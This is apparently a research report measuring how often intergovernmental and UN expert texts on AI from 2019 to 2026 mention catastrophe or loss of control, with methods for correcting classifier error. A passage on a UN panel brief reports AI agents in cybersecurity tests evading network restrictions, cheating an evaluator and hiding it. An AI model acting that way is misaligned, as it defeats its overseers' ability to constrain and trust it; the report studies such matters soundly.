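A classifier's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant passages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of irrelevant passages that it doesn't flag. If 2% of 10,000 passages concern catastrophic risk from AI, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 180 relevant passages and 490 irrelevant ones, so only about 27% of the flagged passages would be relevant.

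| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 670 passages, or 6.7% of the total, which is more than three times the true share of relevant passages. Only 180 of the flagged passages, about 27%, are relevant. The classifier makes far more mistakes on irrelevant passages than on relevant ones because there are so many more of them.

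The same classifier would look excellent in a test where half the passages were relevant, because about 95% of its flags would be correct. Published accuracy scores often come from tests that don't resemble a search for a rare subject. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted harms reported in the news into seven of MIT's broad risk categories. On 300 hand-labelled examples, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on an average of precision and recall. That is a good score, but every example was already a negative impact of AI, so the test did not measure how often the model would flag a paragraph that described no harm.

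In the federal study, the model flagged 38 of the 684 documents as discussing AI pursuing its own goals. If its specificity on that subdomain were 95%, it would flag about 34 documents even if none of them were relevant. Its specificity may well be much higher, but somebody would need to read the 38 documents before concluding that federal bodies discuss the subject at all.

False positives also distort trends. Suppose the true share of relevant passages doubles from 2% to 4%. The flagged share rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%, an increase of about a quarter. If the true share stays at 2% but specificity falls from 95% to 93%, the flagged share rises to 8.7%, slightly more than after a real doubling. Specificity could fall if later documents contained more of the governance language that models misclassify as discussing risks.

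### Correcting the total

If the researcher knows the classifier's error rates, simple algebra can recover the true share. Call the true share *π*, the flagged share *q*, the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*. Flagged passages are either relevant ones that the classifier found or irrelevant ones that it flagged by mistake, so

*q* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)

Solving for the true share gives

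*π* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, or 2%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It corrects the total but cannot identify which of the 670 flagged passages are false positives.

The correction's accuracy depends on the error rates used, and for a rare subject, an error in specificity matters much more than an error in sensitivity. If the classifier's sensitivity were really 80%, the estimate would rise only from 2% to 2.3%. But if its specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would drop to 0.8%, and at 96% it would rise to 3.1%. At 93% the formula gives a negative share. Checking 500 irrelevant passages by hand would typically establish specificity only to within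 about two percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere between zero and about 4%.

Newer methods combine the model's labels with a hand-coded sample. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, and Naoki Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning for social scientists the same year. The simplest version takes the share of passages that the model flags in the whole corpus and adds the human share minus the model's share in a random sample. Because the sample comes from the same corpus, researchers don't have to assume that error rates from another study apply to these documents. Suppose people read 1,000 random passages and find 20 relevant, while the model flags 67 of them. The model's share is 4.7 percentage points too high in the sample, so the researcher subtracts 4.7 points from the 6.7% for the whole corpus and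 again gets 2%.

This doesn't help if the classifier is too inaccurate. In the example, the combined estimate has a margin of error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. Ignoring the model and using only the 20 relevant passages in the sample would give a smaller margin, about 0.9 points. Later versions of prediction-powered inference give the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable.

The researcher could use those 1,000 readings more efficiently by reading all 670 flagged passages and 330 chosen at random from the rest. Reading the flagged passages removes every false positive and leaves the 180 relevant ones. The other 330 will probably contain one relevant passage or none. If they contain none, the classifier missed an estimated maximum of about 85 relevant passages in the unflagged text, by the rule of three. The true total would be between 180 and 265, or 1.8% to 2.7% of the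 corpus. Design-based supervised learning allows this uneven sampling as long as the researcher knows each passage's chance of selection. Reading every flagged passage also lets the researcher publish the relevant ones, which readers will want to see when there are so few.

Agreed texts are usually short enough to read in full, so the model is more useful for long expert and secretariat reports and for checking whether a human reader has missed anything.

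### Disagreement between models and between runs

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that policymakers already use commercial language models to score AI legislation, although the scores vary with the prompt and the model, and the value judgements behind them are rarely visible.

In the incident tests, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also asked the eight models to assign each incident to one of the EU AI Act's risk levels. Four of them agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict, as measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the models' explanations for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers at least as closely as they agreed with each other. But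 the researchers developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new material. They plan to use separate incidents for future checks.

A model can also give different answers to the same input. The researchers ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Taking the majority answer from several runs reduces this random error but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time, such as treating any mention of a regulator as a discussion of governance failure.

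Language models can also give consistent answers with inconsistent reasoning. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether other AI systems had followed instructions in two human-resources tasks. The judges agreed on the yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time, but for instructions that involved counting, the stability of their reasoning was as low as about 19% because they made up numbers. It is therefore safer to count words with an ordinary program, and to treat a model's explanation of why it flagged a passage as a suggestion for a human reader to check.

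Anyone publishing results from a language model should keep the full instructions, the exact model version, its settings, the date of each run and the answer for every passage. Companies update and withdraw their models, so it may be impossible to repeat the work a year later. A model that researchers can download and store avoids this problem, though it may be less accurate.

The model version matters even more in a study of change over time. If one model labels documents from 2019 to 2022 and its successor labels later ones, a small difference in specificity could look like a doubling of interest in catastrophe. The incident tracker's researchers plan to reclassify their whole database when they switch models, and a study of intergovernmental texts should do the same. Even a single model may differ in accuracy between communiqués and expert reports, or between texts from 2019 and 2026,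 so each group of documents needs its own hand-coded sample.

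## What texts agreed by governments say, 2019 to 2026

Nine texts on AI that governments agreed in the OECD, the G7 and the G20 between June 2019 and September 2026 contain none of the core terms. Their text, about 15,600 words in total, does not include "extinction", "existential", any word beginning with "catastroph", or any form of "loss of control". None of the nine is a United Nations text, so the result covers at most three of the four bodies.

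The earliest text is a set of AI principles that the G20 (2019) published as an annex to a ministers' statement. Two more date from October 2023, when the G7, under Japan's presidency, was working on guidance for the most advanced AI systems in what it called the Hiroshima process. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* lists eleven principles, and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands them into more detailed actions. Both are intended for AI developers, but they belong with the agreed texts because the leaders of the G7 (2023) formally welcomed them.

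Ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 3 May 2024. The leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a statement on AI for prosperity a year later at Kananaskis in Canada. The other four texts come from 2026. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) agreed a declaration in Paris, and G7 leaders at the Évian summit issued the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which has one paragraph on AI. Innovation ministers of the G20 (2026) then agreed a statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, together with the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026).

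The near terms in the table are "severe harm", "controllability", "human oversight", "self-replicating" and "shut down", in exactly those forms. The last column gives other wording that a reader might connect with the same dangers. Lengths are estimated to the nearest hundred words and exclude cover pages, page headers and website menus.

| Date | Body | Text | Words | Core terms | Near terms | Other wording |
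|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20 | AI Principles | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | "capacity for human determination" |
| Oct 2023 | G7 | Hiroshima guiding principles | 1,300 | 0 | 0 | "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" |
| Oct 2023 | G7 | Hiroshima code of conduct | 2,400 | 0 | 1 ("self-replicating") | weapons; "chain reaction"; dangerous capabilities, as above |
| May 2024 | OECD | Revised Recommendation | 2,100 | 0 | 0 | "human agency and oversight"; "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned" |
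| June 2025 | G7 | Leaders on AI for prosperity, with annex | 1,800 | 0 | 0 | none |
| May 2026 | G7 | Digital ministers' declaration | 2,600 | 0 | 0 | "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities" |
| June 2026 | G7 | Leaders on growth | 1,300 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Sept 2026 | G20 | Chapel Hill statement | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Sept 2026 | G20 | Carolina Principles | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | none |
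| All | | | 15,600 | 0 | 1 | |

A broader search would not have changed the results much. Searching for any word beginning with "control" gives seven hits, all false positives. Four refer to security or access controls, two to a "controlled environment" for testing AI, and one to the capacity of AI systems to control physical equipment. Allowing two extra words inside "human oversight" is more useful because it finds the OECD's "human agency and oversight".

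Text extracted from the Japanese Foreign Ministry's copy of the growth statement can contain almost every line twice. This would nearly double its length and could make a single hit count as two, so it helps to check the extracted text before repeating the count by computer.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

A core term would have been least surprising in the Hiroshima code. In the first of its eleven actions, the G7 says developers should test their systems repeatedly, especially before release, and lists seven kinds of risk for them to consider. Four of these are biased or unlawful treatment of people, threats to democratic values, dangers to health and safety (such as interference with critical infrastructure), and the use of AI in cyberattacks. The other three are closer to catastrophic risk.

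One risk the G7 names is that advanced AI could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state groups. This is misuse by people, and the AI system might do exactly what its user asked. Most definitions of catastrophic risk from AI still cover such misuse, including those that list engineered diseases among the main routes to mass death.

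The next of the three is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", which contains the only near term in all nine texts. The G7 doesn't explain what would follow if a model copied itself, how bad that might be, or whether people could stop it. The phrase fits the MIT category of AI pursuing its own goals, which includes systems that spread copies of themselves. Readers who know the debate will probably take it as a reference to loss of control, but others could take it for a computer-security problem, something like a worm.

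The last item on the G7's list is the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction with "considerable negative effects" that could reach "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That is well short of all humanity, but the deaths of everyone in a large city would easily pass the threshold of a million deaths in the expert survey that Saeri and colleagues describe. A two-day power cut across the same city could also fit the G7's description. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the sentence concerns catastrophe, so the rule for deciding has to be set before they start counting.

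If all three count as relevant, a search for the core terms finds none of them and a search for the near terms finds one. The zero in the table therefore shows only that the G7 didn't use the core terms, not that it ignored extreme dangers in 2023.

In both Hiroshima documents, the G7 asks organisations to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". This almost certainly refers to people, because "AI actors" is an OECD term for the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate AI, and the Hiroshima documents build on the OECD principles. Out of context, the phrase looks like a warning about AI systems escaping their restrictions, so a language model used as a classifier could wrongly flag it as loss of control. The model would make the same mistake twice, because the wording is identical in the two documents.

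The guiding principles have the same first heading as the code but no list of risks under it. A researcher who included only the principles would find no near term and no mention of nuclear or biological weapons for October 2023. The two documents came from the same governments in the same month and differ mainly in how much detail they give. Later, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extended the eleven principles beyond developers. That text refers back to the earlier one, so the two are not independent evidence of what governments think.

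The code is also weak in ways that word counts don't measure. The G7 describes it as voluntary guidance and asks developers to pay attention to the seven risks only "as appropriate".

Within days of the code's publication, the United States, the EU and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose use of the word "catastrophic" many people regard as the high point of such language. The summit focused on the safety of the most advanced systems, and later summits had wider agendas. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) describes how the Seoul summit of 2024 added the benefits of advanced AI and how the French organisers of the Paris summit of 2025 added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. New Delhi hosted the next summit in 2026. If the later declarations contain less alarming language than Bletchley's, the broader agenda could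 explain much of the difference. Velasco and colleagues also argue that the summits filled a gap, since no other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems. If they are right, the wording at Bletchley is a poor guide to what the OECD, G7 or G20 would write, even when many of the same governments take part.

### The G7 after Hiroshima

The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI for prosperity is almost entirely about getting governments and small firms to use AI. The word "risk" occurs once in about 1,800 words, where the leaders acknowledge developing countries' worries about "disruption and exclusion" from the technological revolution. They usually refer to harm as "negative externalities", the economist's term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, which occurs four times, twice in passages on energy. The leaders mention the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust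 so that more businesses will adopt AI.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 came closer to the concerns of 2023. Under the heading "Promoting Secure AI", they recognise that AI systems may have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. This list omits nuclear weapons, self-replicating models and the chain reaction, which were all on the Hiroshima list. Every danger the ministers name here comes from a fault in the system or a person with bad intentions, and none from a system that resists control. They also promise talks on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, which could cover almost any kind of risk.

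The G7 leaders' growth statement of June 2026 has about a hundred words on AI. The G7 cites the "rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models" and asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss opportunities and potential risks, including in the financial sector. It also asks its group of cyber experts to share more information. The statement contains no core terms, so the rate is zero whether the denominator is the whole statement or only this passage.

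The growth statement alone is weak evidence about the Évian summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations there, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the leaders' agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. Those words are not in the growth statement, so they must come from another text, and a text about evaluating AI models is more likely to mention "loss of control" than one about trade imbalances and oil reserves.

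Bitter adds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies joined the leaders to discuss access to frontier models and AI's potential threats to national security. Three days before the summit opened, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds. The leaders were plainly thinking about the danger of advanced AI, but the growth statement mentions only "potential risks".

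In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counts 25,886 words on information technology, digitalisation, AI and quantum technology in all the G7 leaders' communiqués up to 2025. The 2023 summit has the most, at 3,927 words, but those were only 13% of that year's text. In 2025 the leaders wrote 2,157 words on these subjects, a record 43% of their text. The share was higher in 2025 despite the lower word count because the 2023 texts were about six times as long.

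Scott points out that the 2023 figure would have been even higher if the G7 had launched the Hiroshima process at the May summit instead of in October. Because of when the G7 issued them, the tally excludes the most relevant G7 documents of the period.

The leaders have also made more commitments on AI, with Scott counting about 28 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. Bitter puts digital subjects as a whole at 47% of the commitments in 2025 and says the share fell in 2026, largely because the leaders made so many commitments on other things. Bitter also claims that the share had risen at every summit since 2009, which is hard to reconcile with Scott's finding that leaders did not mention the subject at all in 2010, 2012 or 2020. None of these figures can replace a count of catastrophe terms, because the leaders used the word "risk" only once in the Kananaskis statement, even though AI took up more of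 their attention than ever before.

### From the OECD's principles to Chapel Hill

The G20 drew its AI Principles from the OECD Recommendation of 2019. The G20 annex contains no core terms, so the matching parts of the OECD's text very likely had none either. The OECD changed only the definition of an AI system in November 2023, according to the background pages published with the Recommendation. The 2024 revision contains no core terms, and the Recommendation appears never to have had any.

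The OECD's wording on control became firmer between 2019 and 2024. The G20 annex of 2019 gives a "capacity for human determination" as one example of a safeguard for human rights and democratic values. In the OECD text of 2024, the example is "human agency and oversight", and a new clause provides that there should be ways to override, repair or decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". That clause could apply equally to a superhuman system that had stopped obeying its developers and to a faulty hiring program. Nothing in the text suggests that ministers had the superhuman system in mind.

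The Chapel Hill statement of September 2026 is the latest text in the table and among the most optimistic. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six pillars: innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the consensus "a historic moment of unity". The ministers describe themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so it is unclear whether every G20 member took part.

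The G20 ministers use "risk" four times in about 2,000 words. Two uses concern supply chains. In the other two, the ministers recommend "risk-based approaches" where appropriate and mention protecting people from unspecified risks. They use "safety" once, in a list of data that AI could help trading partners compare. The ministers say that AI can lead the world to "an abundant future of prosperity for all" and that consumers will determine which models best meet their needs.

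They also acknowledge the AI Principles of 2019, which call for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe". A member that cared about safety could therefore argue that the commitment still stands. But the new text repeats none of that language, and a word count would not include the cross-reference.

The G20's Carolina Principles cover emerging technologies in general, and advise governments to rely on existing regulation where they can and add new rules only to fill gaps. They warn against moving too slowly, and say ministers should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they evaluate regulation. The advice on regulatory experiments allows for "appropriate risk management", but the document contains no form of the word "safe".

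### Risk and safety in general

A row of zeros can't show a change in tone, so the table below also counts two more ordinary terms, "risk" (including "risks" and "risk-based") and words beginning with "safe" other than "safeguard". Neither is among the core or near terms. Most uses have nothing to do with catastrophe, and some have nothing to do with AI.

| Text | "risk" | Per 1,000 words | "safe", "safety" |
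|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hiroshima guiding principles, 2023 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | 49 | 20 | 15 |
| OECD Recommendation, 2024 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| G7 leaders on AI, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G7 digital ministers, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| G7 leaders on growth, 2026 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Chapel Hill statement, 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

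In the G7 texts, the rate for "risk" falls from 18 per 1,000 words in the two from 2023 to under 4 in the three from 2025 and 2026. The Hiroshima code supplies the most hits, 49 of the 106 in the table, but the 2023 rate is still 13 without it. If anything, the later rate is too high, because only one of the nine hits in the growth statement is about AI, and about half of the digital ministers' hits are in a section on protecting children online.

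The use of "safety" changed in a similar way. In 2023 the G7's phrase was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". In 2025 and 2026 it was "secure, responsible and trustworthy", and the only "safe" in the 2025 statement is in the title of a 2024 plan. All eight uses in the digital ministers' declaration concern children and the internet. The two uses in the growth statement refer to ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz and to social safety nets.

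The size of the fall in the use of catastrophic-risk terms deserves little weight because the texts had different purposes. The Hiroshima documents are instructions for managing risk, while the later ones are mostly plans for growth.

### The trend and its uncertainty

The core terms do not appear in any body's counted texts. The last column below uses the rule of three to show how high the underlying rate could be.

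| Body | Texts | Words | Core terms | Upper 95% limit per 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 1 | 2,100 | 0 | 143 |
| G7 | 5 | 9,400 | 0 | 32 |
| G20 | 3 | 4,100 | 0 | 73 |
| UN | 0 | – | – | – |
| All | 9 | 15,600 | 0 | 19 |

A rate of 19 per 100,000 words would mean one core term in about every three texts of this length, so the count rules out frequent use but not occasional use. Counting documents instead of words gives a similar result. If 28% of all such texts contained a core term, a set of nine would still contain none 5% of the time. This calculation slightly overstates the certainty because it treats the nine texts as independent, and two pairs of them came from the same negotiations.

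The comparison over time is weaker still. The only counted text from before 2023 is the G20 annex, which has 1,000 words, so the upper limit on its rate is 300 terms per 100,000 words. The rate could have risen or fallen a good deal since then without these figures showing it. The evidence doesn't support the idea that the OECD, G7 and G20 have begun to write about extinction or catastrophe in their agreed texts, but it can't rule out a small change.

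Leaving out the Hiroshima code raises the overall upper limit for core terms from 19 to 23 but changes no other core-term result. It also removes the only near term. Because the core-term total is zero, removing a text can't change it, so it is more useful to look for texts outside the count that could change it if added.

For the G7, the main gap is 2024, the year after the Hiroshima summit. The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings* lists ministerial meetings in Italy in March and October that year. The other gaps are a December 2025 ministerial declaration on AI for growth, quantum technologies and supply chains (G7, 2025) and the eight other declarations from Évian. The texts on growth are less likely to contain a core term than those of 2024.

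The gap in the G20 material is the leaders' declarations. The 2024 Rio declaration has a passage on AI, and the Johannesburg declaration (G20, 2025) opens with solidarity, equality and sustainability. An earlier text by G20 digital economy ministers gives some idea of the usual concerns, listing possible effects of AI on work, critical systems, security, trust, ethics and human rights.

The UN is the largest gap. Its row is blank because its texts were not counted, not because the count was zero. A count would have to cover at least UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation; General Assembly resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 and the Global Digital Compact, all from 2024; and resolution 79/325 of 2025, which set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It should probably also cover the Assembly's December 2025 review of its work on the information society, which the Assembly adopted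 by consensus, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Tanner and colleagues' account of the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, gives some indication of what such texts might emphasise. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. Human oversight was on the Dialogue's agenda, so near terms may well be more common at the UN than in the nine texts above. Neither the submissions nor the agenda item shows whether UN texts are likely to use "catastrophic" or "extinction".

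The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and their declaration will be the next document added to the count. The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume of articles by leaders and analysts, advertises material on "supporting super intelligence". Neither list of terms includes that expression, which here refers to something to encourage. If the leaders' declaration ran to 10,000 words and contained one relevant core term, the overall rate would rise from zero to about 4 per 100,000 words, and the share of documents containing such a term would rise from none in nine to one in ten.

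## What expert and secretariat reports say, 2019 to 2026

Experts who write for the United Nations use words that governments left out of their agreed texts. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI used core terms eight times in its first report. Two months later, it published a brief about humans losing control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own.

The count below covers all of the July report. It leaves out the OECD's 2023 foresight notes and 2024 report on future AI risks, the UN advisory body's interim and final reports, and the UN Global Risk Report published in 2025. It therefore gives no rate for any year before 2026. Adding those texts would require allowing for their purposes as well as their dates, because reports on future AI risks probably mention catastrophe more than reports on skills or trade. The Global Risk Report covers global risks of every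 kind, so anyone counting its terms would have to check whether each "catastrophic" refers to AI.

### Who is responsible for the July report

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They first met in March and finished the report about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. UN staff helped a good deal. The United Nations lists three people from United Nations University who edited the text and supported the drafting, and nine rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO and the ITU. But the three editors reported to the panel on matters of substance, so this is an expert report rather than a secretariat text.

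The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the report's disclaimer says it "does not represent the views of the United Nations" or of any government. In a September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel adds that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. But the report carries a UN copyright notice and UN publication numbers, so a library catalogue will list it as a UN document.

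The members also faced an easier standard of agreement than diplomats do, because they affirm only "broad" agreement and nobody has to endorse every point. A single member who objected to the word "catastrophic" could not necessarily hold up agreement, whereas a single state in the General Assembly could. The word is therefore weaker evidence of general agreement here than it would be in a resolution, even though the members come from countries as politically different as the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

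### The eight hits

The report has eight hits in roughly 19,000 words, excluding references, or about 42 per 100,000 words. If that word count is 2,000 too high, the rate is 47. Five of the hits are "loss of control", two are "catastrophic" and one is "losing control". "Extinction" and "existential" do not appear.

| Part of the report | Wording | What the panel says |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | "catastrophic outcomes" | The gap between AI capabilities and risk management may lead to them |
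| Measuring AI | "loss-of-control scenarios" | Deception by AI models is relevant to them |
| AI agents | "Loss of control" (heading) and "losing control" | The risk grows significantly as systems get more agency |
| AI agents | "loss of control" | AI that helps to build AI makes it more likely |
| AI agents | "catastrophic harm" | Better rules are needed so that society does not deploy systems that could cause it |
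| Security | "loss of control" (twice) | It is a prominent risk, alongside bias, deception and sycophancy |

All eight hits concern AI, so precision is 100% if any mention of losing control of an AI system counts as relevant. A stricter rule would keep far fewer. The panel never says in this report that loss of control would kill large numbers of people or disempower humanity. In the security chapter, it lists loss of control beside sycophancy (the habit of flattering users), and nearly the same list appears in both a summary box and a bullet point, so two of the hits come from one idea.

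The sentence in the executive summary is also milder in context. After warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", the panel gives an example of human misuse, in which inexperienced people use advanced AI for fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. The panel then discusses AI systems that disobey instructions, but does not say whether it would call their consequences catastrophic too.

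A program that searches for "loss of control" with spaces will miss one hit, the hyphenated "loss-of-control scenarios", and count only seven. Allowing an extra word in the middle of the phrases, which would catch "loss of human control", adds only one match in this report. That match is false, because the panel is saying that countries relying on foreign AI risk "losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards.

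The near terms occur twelve times: "human oversight" nine times, "shut down" twice and "controllability" once. Most of the oversight passages discuss how to supervise software that works quickly and without a person at each step. Two of the nine uses of "human oversight" break across a line in the PDF, so a careless text conversion could lose them.

Some of the panel's gravest passages contain no core term. In discussing gaps in the evidence, the panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make engineered biological agents, and that science poorly understands when this could lead to deliberately created pandemics. That passage contains no near term either. In the chapter on governance, the panel says reliable ways of retaining control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped", and cites *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute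 on building AI that accepts correction. A search for the near terms finds this warning only because the same sentence begins with a separate point about human oversight. The panel also lists "self-improving agents" among likely long-term trends, without a warning. Some definitions of loss of control include systems that improve themselves, so a language model using such a definition might flag this neutral forecast.

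The General Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military AI, so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons. This removes a common source of false hits for "human control", but it also prevents the panel from discussing some routes to catastrophe that other experts would include.

### The brief on losing human control

The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It covers a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the brief's web page, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions. They also communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. People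 had set up the tests, but nobody directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

According to the press release, the brief defines loss of control over an autonomous AI system as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop it. This definition does not require great damage or a permanent loss, so it might cover an incident that people eventually contained, as they did this one. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, reserves the term for systems with no clear path back to human control. The panel calls the more serious case "severe" loss of control. Researchers should therefore record whether the word "severe" is present, because two hits in the same document can refer to very different events.

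The panel declines to give a probability or date for the severe case. It says only that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. In the press release, it adds that the uncertainty is not evidence of safety.

The brief also uses the word "extinction", which the panel had not used in July. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the panel as writing that some experts "consider outcomes like human marginalisation or extinction plausible" while others dismiss them as highly unlikely. The panel then says that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. This is a relevant hit for "extinction", but the panel is reporting a disagreement without taking a side, so it would be wrong to count the passage as a UN warning of extinction or as a denial.

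Tucker and colleagues think the panel framed the incident wrongly. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, taking harmful shortcuts because they had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They would treat the breach as a failure of security and corporate conduct, for which legal liability is a familiar remedy. They also object that the panel relies on contested claims about catastrophe when the companies' behaviour is already reason enough to act.

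The panel also considers the simpler explanation. It describes the immediate lesson as one of neglected cybersecurity practices, and discusses liability as well as technical controls. But it worries more that training can give agents goals of their own, which is at least a reasonable worry when agents have cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. The dispute matters for counting because Tucker and colleagues could have used the same facts to describe the breach as corporate negligence, and a search for the core terms might then have found nothing. The number of hits in the brief therefore depends partly on which explanation its writers found most useful.

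### How one brief changes a UN total

A literal search for "losing control" misses the title of the brief because "human" comes between the two words. The panel's web page also gives the title as "Loss of Human Control Risks", which a literal search for "loss of control" misses. Allowing one extra word between the search terms would catch both versions. This rule was useless for the July report but matters for the September brief, which is a good reason to settle on it before searching either document.

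Whatever the exact total, a brief devoted to this subject will dominate any UN figure for 2026. If the brief had, for illustration, 10,000 words and 50 core terms, adding it to the July report would raise the total from 8 hits to 58 and the rate from 42 to 200 per 100,000 words. The document share would stay at 100%, because both texts contain core terms. If the panel had chosen AI and the environment for its first brief, a subject it has on its list for later, the rate might have fallen instead, even with the same experts holding the same opinions.

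Including the press release in the corpus would make the problem worse. It uses "loss of control" four times in about 800 words, a rate of 500 per 100,000, which is about twelve times the July report's rate. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together in 2026* (2026) is a copy of the release on another UN website. A program that collected both pages would add eight hits from a single short text, as many as the whole July report contains.

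The brief may also change. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" and says it will post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed below. Copy-editing alone could change a later count by a few hits.

### The July report and its press coverage

Much of the coverage in July rested on a remark by Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, that nobody can rule out "catastrophic harm". The phrase appears once in the report, where the panel argues that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should catch up with AI agents so that society does not deploy systems with the potential for such harm. Because that passage is a recommendation about prevention, it does not confirm Bengio's remark.

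Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) uses another phrase that does not occur in the report, "catastrophic risks". It fairly paraphrases "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but putting it in the headline makes one sentence from the executive summary look like a main finding. On its own web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the central warning as safeguards being unable to keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities, and that description contains none of the core terms.

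In Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), a UN news story, Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, says that risks to societies, security and "the human species" are already "too high". The report never mentions the human species and does not judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* includes a comment by Bengio on deceptive AI in its list of details "from the preliminary report", which shows how easily the co-chairs' comments can be confused with the report's contents.

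UN officials emphasized other themes. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, spoke in a United Nations announcement about displaced workers, inequality and dependence on foreign systems. The report also covers all of these, at much greater length than loss of control. Read alone, Gill's statement and the Reuters headline would give very different impressions of the report's contents.

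The UN's own news pages belong with the secretariat texts. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), a UN News guide to the report, includes a bullet point on loss of control. The same guide appears under the same title on the site of UNRIC, a UN regional information centre, so, like the press release, it can enter a corpus twice. Removing the duplicate still leaves a journalist's summary of passages that the count already includes.

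Coverage of the September brief varied just as much. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) largely condenses the press release but contains no core terms, while the release has four. AFP's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), published the next day, reported in its headline that the panel warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. Counts of core terms in news about the same panel document could range from none to several, depending on which agency's story is used.

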